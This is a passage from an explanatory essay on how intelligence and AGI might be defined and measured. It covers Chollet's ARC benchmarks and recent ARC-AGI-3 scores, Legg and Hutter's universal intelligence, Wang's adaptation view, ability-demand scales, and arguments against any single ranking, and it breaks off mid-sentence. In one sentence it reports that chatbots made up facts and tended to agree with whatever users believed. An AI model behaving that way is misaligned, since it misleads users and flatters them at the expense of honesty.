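Chollet thinks that learning efficiency needs reference to people. His argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that any two methods of solving problems do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program is given the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to guess the next one. One method guesses 0, based on the assumption that patterns continue, and another guesses 1. If every sequence of digits is equally likely, both are right half the time. A method can beat chance only if its assumptions suit the problems it will meet.

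The theorem doesn't settle the matter by itself. Our universe is full of regularities, so the problems that come up are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems, and some method might be good at nearly all of them. Chollet accepts this, but argues separately that human intelligence, at least, is not such a method. He compares it with physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb mountains but not survive on the surface of Venus. The mind has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

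Chollet holds that a system is general only over some range of tasks, and that a measure of intelligence has to specify that range. He chooses the tasks that matter to people and calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but "necessary". He therefore rejects universal intelligence, a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that covers all computable environments.

Chollet's argument that a range is needed is stronger than his argument that it should be the human one. He chooses the human range for a practical reason, which is that researchers can't currently approach and test any other in a meaningful way. Someone who found another workable range could accept the rest of his argument.

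People also play a smaller part in this standard than in the AGI score. They determine which tasks count and what pace of learning is normal, but not which parts a mind must have. In principle, a system with no hearing and no separate working memory could do as well as a person.

#### Core knowledge

A fair comparison also requires similar starting points, and people don't start from nothing. Chollet relies on the theory of core knowledge from developmental psychology, which holds that humans are born with a few basic expectations about the world:

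- Objects hold together, persist when out of sight, and affect one another only by contact.
- Some things are agents, which act to reach goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Chollet proposed that a test for both people and machines should assume only these four systems of knowledge, so that no one gains from knowing a language or having played chess. He concedes that psychologists have not settled exactly what is innate.

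### The ARC benchmarks

In 2019 Chollet published such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1). Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle.

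According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models did badly on ARC for five years, until the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, even though they kept improving on other tests as developers added training data and computing power. This was good evidence for Chollet's view that more data does not give models the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the benchmarks. In 2025 it added ARC-AGI-2, with puzzles of the same kind that take people about ten times as long. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

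Developers may also have produced some of this skill by training models on similar puzzles. They can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the solutions that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of this type will be new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model's training data evidently included the format, but this doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

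#### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a different kind of test made up of 135 small games, called environments. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player acts by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to do it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games contain no letters, digits, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

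The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline. For each level that the AI completes, it is

(human baseline / AI's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and the AI needs 20, it scores 25% for that level. If it needs 50, it scores 4%, and the tester stops the run there. An AI can score slightly above 100% on a level by beating the human baseline, but its total for an environment can't exceed 100%.

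Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people on each level scores only 25%. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that the AI solved 40% of the games.

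Ten members of the public tried each environment, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize says on this basis that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but this doesn't show that a typical person can. The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

ARC Prize initially set a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best score was then 0.37%. After ARC Prize revised the scoring in April, the best score for the models available at the launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The progress since then has been very fast:

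| Model | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, rescored in April | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The July figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and both September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

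### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and input during a task. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and condensed the record of a long game so that Astra could keep using it.

The adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

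ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the people who designed the harness, as with the engineer who solves the IQ puzzle. ARC Prize therefore decided not to use harnesses for its official scores.

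OpenAI's adapter is different because it preserves a model's reasoning, which is useful for almost any long task. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings were fair if every customer could use them, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between companies with different settings but found it acceptable as long as testers state the settings and the cost.

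That seems right, and it fits his formal definition, in which an intelligent system includes the part that updates itself in response to experience. A harness that discards what a model has just worked out therefore changes the system being tested. The people in the comparison remembered what they had tried and why, whereas playing under the Standard harness is more like having amnesia and a notebook. The two scores are best understood as results for two different systems that contain the same model.

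ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies under equal conditions, and thinks that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Many news reports, including TNW's, compare Astra's other score, 99.9%, with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement between the models.

### Does the score measure learning efficiency?

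With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If action efficiency is the same as learning efficiency, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) assumes, Astra learned these games faster than people do. But Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game and leaves out training. In 2019 Chollet advised against giving such a test to AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, which seems to exclude every large language model.

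ARC Prize can reply that only relevant knowledge counts as a prior. Knowing French history doesn't help anyone through a maze of coloured squares, so if the games are new, a vast training set gives little advantage. To make them new, ARC Prize checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would suggest that the games were too similar. It also made the private games, on which it bases the official scores, deliberately different from the public ones.

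The defence therefore depends on how new the games are to the models, which is in some doubt. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over the earlier Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, although he can't tell from his results what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and counting actions isn't enough to distinguish between them.

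This measure also counts only an AI's moves, not how much it computes between them. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game. Chollet's formula doesn't cover the cost of computing either, though he suggests that other versions could.

Even among systems with equal training, the one that takes fewer actions does not necessarily reason better. A careful player may sensibly spend a few moves checking a rule before relying on it, and this lowers its score. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts action counts as useful evidence but warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency. A model that takes as many steps as a person may also have understood the game in quite different terms from that person.

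ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system retains a new skill after the game ends, so a system could get a perfect result and still score zero for long-term memory storage in the AGI score. The test omits much of what we usually want from learning, even though it came from a definition of intelligence based on learning.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn "any skill a human can" and learn it just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 covers a small part of that. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas someone who starts a business or a research project has to deal with other people, chance and changing goals. ARC Prize said at the launch, before Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It calls the result a major milestone and admits it had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they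 could solve the games. Instead, once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

Earlier results are another reason for caution. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a system with human-level results on ARC would be able to learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of his newsletter, Alberto points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both of the older ARC tests but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the difference was due to the harness. Still, excellent results on one kind of new puzzle did not guarantee good results on another, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 may not guarantee good results on the test that follows it.

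ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Changing the tests doesn't necessarily move the goalposts, because ARC Prize's definition has stayed the same and each test may cover only some of the skills a person can learn. However, one clear failure can refute the claim that a system can learn "any skill a human can", while no finite number of successes can prove it. ARC puzzles were also informative because ordinary people found them easy and machines didn't. Few people could improve an AI system, so a model that fails to do so may still have every ability an ordinary person has.

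## The case for a definition that does not refer to humans

Human-based standards of intelligence start from what people can do or learn, so they are little help to researchers who want to know how intelligent an animal is. These researchers couldn't learn much about a honeybee's intelligence from ARC-AGI-3, or about a crow's from a calculus exam. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a definition that would cover people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without a body, as well as machines that nobody has built yet.

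### Why leave people out?

If researchers wrote a separate test for each kind of mind, as psychologists do for children and adults, nobody could compare a dog's score on one test with a robot's score on another.

Giving human tests to animals and machines has other problems. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. People rely mostly on sight, so a test that seems fair to its human author could underrate a rat. IQ scores are also relative to a population. The equivalent for machines would compare each machine with a population that changes every few months, so a machine's score could fall even if the machine stayed the same.

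Legg and Hutter's more basic reason is that they regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning, which help people reach their goals. They think other abilities, including some that humans lack, could produce the same effect. On this view, a list of abilities like the one behind the AGI score describes only one way of being intelligent.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at this definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It doesn't mention humans, although it summarises what people have written about intelligence, mostly human intelligence.

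### The formula for universal intelligence

An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a task's goal to a cat or to some machines.

In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

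Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It can involve chance, but a computer must be able to calculate the probabilities.
- V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total can't exceed 1.
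- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A trillion random digits have no such program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ_μ means that we add up the results for all such environments.
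- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The unequal weights are also why they think the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure.

IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next number is 58. The usual answer is better only because the rule behind it is simpler.

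An agent that expects simple rules can go wrong in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Players who say yes get the note. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. The formula adds up results over all environments, including such cases, so an agent that expects simple patterns gains more than it loses.

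*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. The comparison with IQ tests is a weak justification because it depends on which answers people consider intelligent, and the measure is supposed to be independent of people.

#### Which agents score well

Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It plays chess superbly, but the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue would gain little from other tasks. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a very basic program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. A program that also plans two steps ahead would generally do even better.

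Legg and Hutter don't know how people would rank on their measure. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and most computable environments are nothing like what our eyes and ears receive. Unlike the AGI score, which uses an educated adult as the standard, their measure treats an adult as one more agent to test.

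AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible universal intelligence by definition, but no computer can run it. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

Universal intelligence rewards fast learning, since agents that learn quickly start to receive reward sooner. But unlike Chollet's formula, it doesn't penalise built-in knowledge. A huge table with a good action prepared for every situation would score very high. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want machines that work well in many environments and don't mind how they do it.

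### One pair of agents, two rankings

Suppose that there are only two environments (the numbers are invented):

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest program | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Agent A's reward | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent B's reward | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The scores are

A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32 = 0.116

B: 0.4 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.081

B earns more reward altogether, but A has the higher score because it does better in the simpler environment.

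Which environment is simpler depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard, a program for chess can be very short. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, a theoretical computer that determines how long each program is. On another reference machine, environment 1 might take 5 bits and environment 2 only 3. The scores are then

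A: 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.041

B: 0.4 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/8 = 0.138

Now B is far ahead, although both agents behave exactly as before.

The choice of reference machine can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines lengthens each shortest program by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits are negligible in a program of a billion bits, but the formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so even ten extra bits divide the weight by about 1,000.

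### Leike and Hutter's objection

Hutter himself later helped show how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Agents that happen to start with the right action score above 0.999, and those that start with the wrong one score below 0.001, almost regardless of what else they can do.

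Whoever designs the reference machine also chooses which action leads to heaven, where reward is always at its maximum, and so can decide which agent scores highest. Leike and Hutter prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, will score almost as high as possible on some reference machine. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the test uses its own reference machine, but it can score close to 0 on another where other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

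Someone who predicts a series of digits recovers from a poor choice of reference machine after a limited number of extra mistakes, because the next digit appears whatever they guessed. An agent that acts may not recover, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI starts out almost certain that any departure from a routine leads to hell, it will follow the routine for as long as the rewards are reasonably good, and never discover that this belief is false.

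The problem is worse than the similar one with the AGI score. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so it stayed ahead whatever weights the domains were given. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can have this kind of lead across all computable environments, because for any behaviour, however foolish, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternative.

#### Can a natural reference machine solve the problem?

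Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, so they allowed only simple machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and they found that natural choices of machine did not much affect the order of their basic example programs.

This is a reasonable answer to the heaven-and-hell example. A machine with a particular heaven and hell built in is clearly not a neutral choice, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily the others can imitate them, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to require short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but then one has to choose the standard machine.

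The 2015 result leaves open whether sensible reference machines give sensible rankings. It does refute the claim that the formula alone is objective, because someone has to judge which machines are sensible. That judgement need not be about humans, but it is still unclear whether any weighting of environments can be neutral.

#### A definition that nobody can calculate

Like the terms in Chollet's formula, an agent's universal intelligence depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people run a limited set of statistical tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence that followed a pattern but still counted as random.

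Testers could approximate universal intelligence in a similar way, by generating random programs that describe environments, trying the agent in each one, and weighting the results by program length. To make complexity calculable, they could use a version of it that also accounts for running time.

The comparison with randomness defends having an ideal that no test fully captures, but it defends the tests themselves less well. The shortest programs would have the most influence on the result, and changing the reference machine can easily change which programs are shortest. Two honest testers using different programming languages could therefore rank the same agents differently.

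### Adaptation as the definition

AIXI is so capable partly because it has unlimited time to calculate. By contrast, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

Wang explains the condition in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Every real system's hardware has limited storage and speed, so a definition of intelligence should fit systems that work under these limits. He also points out that people learn most of their solutions to problems, and may solve the same problem differently as they gain experience. Someone driving to work, for example, doesn't know the state of every road and has no time to compare every route, but can learn to avoid a bridge that often floods. A pocket calculator is good at sums but always does them in the same way, so it isn't intelligent under this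 definition. AIXI doesn't seem to qualify either, because it has unlimited computing time.

Legg and Hutter argue that the condition of limited resources, which appears in an earlier version of Wang's definition and in some others, is either superfluous or wrong. If every possible system has limited resources, a definition need not mention them. If someone invented a computer without such limits, it would be odd to deny that the very powerful machines it made possible were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

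The example of the rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size or computing power. It doesn't count against Wang's definition, which requires a system to cope with limited resources but doesn't rate it as more intelligent for having fewer. The point about unlimited computers is more serious, although such machines may be impossible. Wang can reply that a definition should guide research, and that researchers will only build machines with limits. Leading to fruitful research is one of his four criteria for a good definition, along with being close to common usage, drawing a sharp boundary and being simple.

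*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of this but recommends giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. This would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. It would also make comparisons easier, since Wang's short definition describes what kind of system is intelligent but provides no scale for measuring how much more intelligent a crow is than a honeybee.

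Michael Timothy Bennett also understands intelligence as adaptation. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Although scientist is a human profession, forming and testing hypotheses doesn't obviously require human senses or a human kind of memory. Taken literally, this standard is in one way higher than the AGI score, because few well-educated adults could do original research.

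### Measuring how difficult a task is

In most intelligence tests, a question's difficulty depends on how many people can answer it. José Hernández-Orallo has worked since the 1990s on ways to determine difficulty from the task itself.

He and a colleague described an early result, the C-Test, in 1998. Legg and Hutter present it as a relative of their own measure. The test consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, but each has a calculated complexity. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, because it alternates between a series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that skips forwards (a, c, e). The next letter is g. In each question, the simplest rule is much simpler than any other rule that fits, which also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

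People have taken the C-Test, with results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable. They mainly criticise it for testing only prediction, whereas an agent in the real world also has to act. The test is also limited because nobody can calculate the complexity of an ordinary task, such as advising a patient or summarising a contract, in the same way.

#### Rating tasks by what they demand

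Hernández-Orallo's more recent work covers far more kinds of task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), including Hernández-Orallo and Kyllonen, rate each task by the demands it makes and each AI system by the demands it can meet. *Nature* has since published the study, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

They start from a weakness of ordinary test scores. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems. This tells us little about whether it will solve a particular problem, or how well it will do on another mathematics test. Zhou and colleagues replace the single percentage with 18 scales:

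- Eleven are for general abilities. They cover attention, understanding and producing language, forming new concepts, and modelling other minds. There are also three for metacognition and three for logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning.
- Five are for knowledge of the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities, the formal sciences, the applied sciences and everyday life.
- Two are for other things that make a task harder, namely how unusual it is and how long it takes.

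The last two help to separate ability from other causes of success or failure. A system may answer a common question correctly because it has memorised the answer. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require more mathematical ability.

The method has four steps:

1. **Rate the questions.** Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or above on every scale, where 0 means that it makes no such demand. For example, a child called Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Where will Sally look for it? Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.
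2. **Test the system.** It answers all the questions, and the testers record which answers are right.
3. **Find its abilities.** On each scale, the system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, the testers leave out questions that make a higher demand on some other scale.
4. **Compare abilities with demands.** Suppose that a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, and the reason is its second ability.

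Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, which took 289,944 ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the questions using written instructions and three examples for each level. The researchers then tested 15 language models, all from early 2025 or before.

One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It got 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions used for this estimate right. If a tester repeated the 699 questions at level 5 five hundred times each, its average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because it would do just as well as before at each level. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either, because Zhou and colleagues calculate each model's abilities from its own results. In a factor analysis, adding a few new models can change the factors.

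#### How well the scales predict success

To predict results better than a simple comparison of levels can, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical model, which they call an assessor, for each AI system. The assessor takes a question's ratings on the 18 scales and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the system will answer correctly.

They compared the assessor with two kinds of rival predictor, one that used numerical representations of the text and one that was a language model trained for the purpose. On new questions from familiar tasks, the assessor separated successes from failures about as well as the best rival. It was considerably better calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 70% chance of success, the system succeeded closer to 70% of the time. On tasks and benchmarks it had not seen, it predicted substantially better than the best rival.

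The results on unfamiliar tasks are the best evidence for the scales, because a description that fitted only the original benchmarks would probably have failed on new ones. In the ability profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length did better in logic, mathematics, abstraction and, to the researchers' surprise, social understanding.

There are two reasons for caution. Most of the questions in the 20 benchmarks require no social understanding or spatial reasoning, so the evidence on those scales is thinner. The scales also have no upper limit, but the existing questions are limited in difficulty, so testing stronger systems would require writing new ones at level 7 or 8.

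### How far the scales still depend on people

The scales don't need a human baseline. A system's ability is 4.3 whether most people would reach 2 or 6, whereas in the DeepMind framework a system's result is the percentage of people it outperforms. In this sense, Zhou and colleagues have achieved the absolute measure that Legg and Hutter wanted.

The list of abilities isn't a copy of CHC theory. It comes from an earlier taxonomy based on human psychology and research on animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues say that working memory and processing speed, which make up 20% of the AGI score, are "not very insightful for AI systems". But people developed most of the remaining concepts to describe one another, and the researchers chose them partly for that reason. They want the results to explain a system's behaviour in terms that people understand.

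Human judgement also affects the levels. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a level for each. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.86 on average. This shows that GPT-4o applies the scales much as people do, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true level to compare either set with. Two of the scales refer to people directly. The length scale is based on how long a fully competent human would need, and the everyday knowledge scale covers what most people in a society pick up from daily life.

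One of the study's secondary authors calls the abilities "general (universal)" in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, while admitting to a likely bias. The evidence doesn't yet show that they are universal, because the first version of the scales works only with text, and all 15 systems were language models, which learned from human writing. Good predictions for these models don't show that the scales would work for a honeybee or for a machine not trained on human writing.

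The dependence on human concepts could matter for language models too. Suppose a quirk in how a model processes text makes it often fail at a kind of question that people find easy. These questions would get low ratings on every scale, so the assessor could not distinguish them from other easy questions that the model can answer. Researchers could add a scale for the quirk, but only after noticing it. The C-Test avoids this reliance on human judgement by calculating complexity, but only for letter puzzles.

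## The case against any single standard

The AGI score, learning efficiency and universal intelligence measure different things, but each can put very different minds on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such scale exists, because minds can be good at so many different things that any single ranking depends on arbitrary choices.

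### The linear model of intelligence

The two philosophers reject what they call the linear model, on which we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Many predictions about AI rely on this model. In the usual story, AI advances from narrow systems to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence, which far exceeds people in practically every field. The idea of an "intelligence explosion" also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow very quickly.

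The human level is an important mark on this scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that it is shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled.

The human standard shifts because people revise it when machines reach it, as they did after chess. But this is an objection to using the term "human-level" AI loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues share this objection and wrote a fixed list of abilities to address it.

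The mark is vague because it is unclear how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one, and combine the results in a formula that penalises serious gaps. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a system might score 3.56 on this model, but that another model about as plausible would give a very different result. Critics already dispute the AGI score's formula. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the domain scores, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with no lasting memory is generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed.

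One objection to the human standard is that the choice of species is arbitrary. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they do poorly at human tasks such as spelling, so choosing humans over them needs a justification. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic. They also read slowly, forget skills, and can hardly do two demanding tasks at once. A test based on people will tend to emphasize what people do well.

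Even a test based on people has to leave some human abilities out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one version of CHC theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. Dropping them is reasonable in a test of the mind, but if all sixteen had counted equally, a system with none of those six could have scored at most 10/16, or 62.5%.

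### Why no weighting is neutral

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think anyone can add up results across goals and environments without arbitrary weights.

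People, too, succeed in only a few environments. Most human plans would fail in the deep sea or in midair. Judging people by a dolphin's standard, such as whether they can communicate by echolocation, would be about as fair as judging a language model by how it performs on a server in the desert with no power.

The weights would matter less if all abilities rose and fell together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that they do, citing Howard Gardner's work on separate human intelligences. This part of their case is weak because people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, though machines' scores may not.

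If one system is at least as good as another at every ability, it scores at least as high however the abilities are weighted. But this gets rarer as the list of abilities grows. Suppose two systems are equally likely to be better at any given ability, and the abilities are unrelated. The chance that one of them leads in everything is 1/2 for two abilities and only 1/512 for ten. Correlations between abilities raise that chance.

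Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out a complete ranking of minds, but many particular comparisons still hold on nearly any sensible weighting. They themselves say, for example, that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

### Savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider. Her *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) describes "savant systems", which far exceed people in some abilities and fall well short in others. She counts the chatbots of the time among them. They could write ten pages in seconds, but they made up facts and tended to agree with whatever the user believed.

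Schneider thinks these chatbots are general intelligences because they combine information from many subjects and several kinds of input. But they are not what she calls "strict AGI", which behaves like a normal human on cognitive tasks. She doubts that AI will ever pass through that stage. Even if developers fixed every weakness, they would have to "dumb down" the strengths to make the system behave like a person, and they have no reason to. Anyone who expects a humanlike machine to arrive first may therefore miss the signs of superintelligence.

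This is a good argument against requiring AI to be indistinguishable from people, but it doesn't count against the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for a system that can "match or exceed" an educated adult, so superhuman strengths don't lower the score. A savant system would score 100% if its weaknesses were fixed, and so would a superintelligence that beat people at everything. Schneider's warning still applies to a system that becomes dangerously good at one thing while its total score remains low.

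### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the terms "familiar intelligence" and "strange intelligence". (They note that many autistic people dislike the label "savant", which has fed stereotypes about them.) An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. It can also be familiar in one way and strange in another. For example, a chatbot may write like a person but produce the words by a very different process.

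They expect AI to remain strange, and draw two lessons for testing it:

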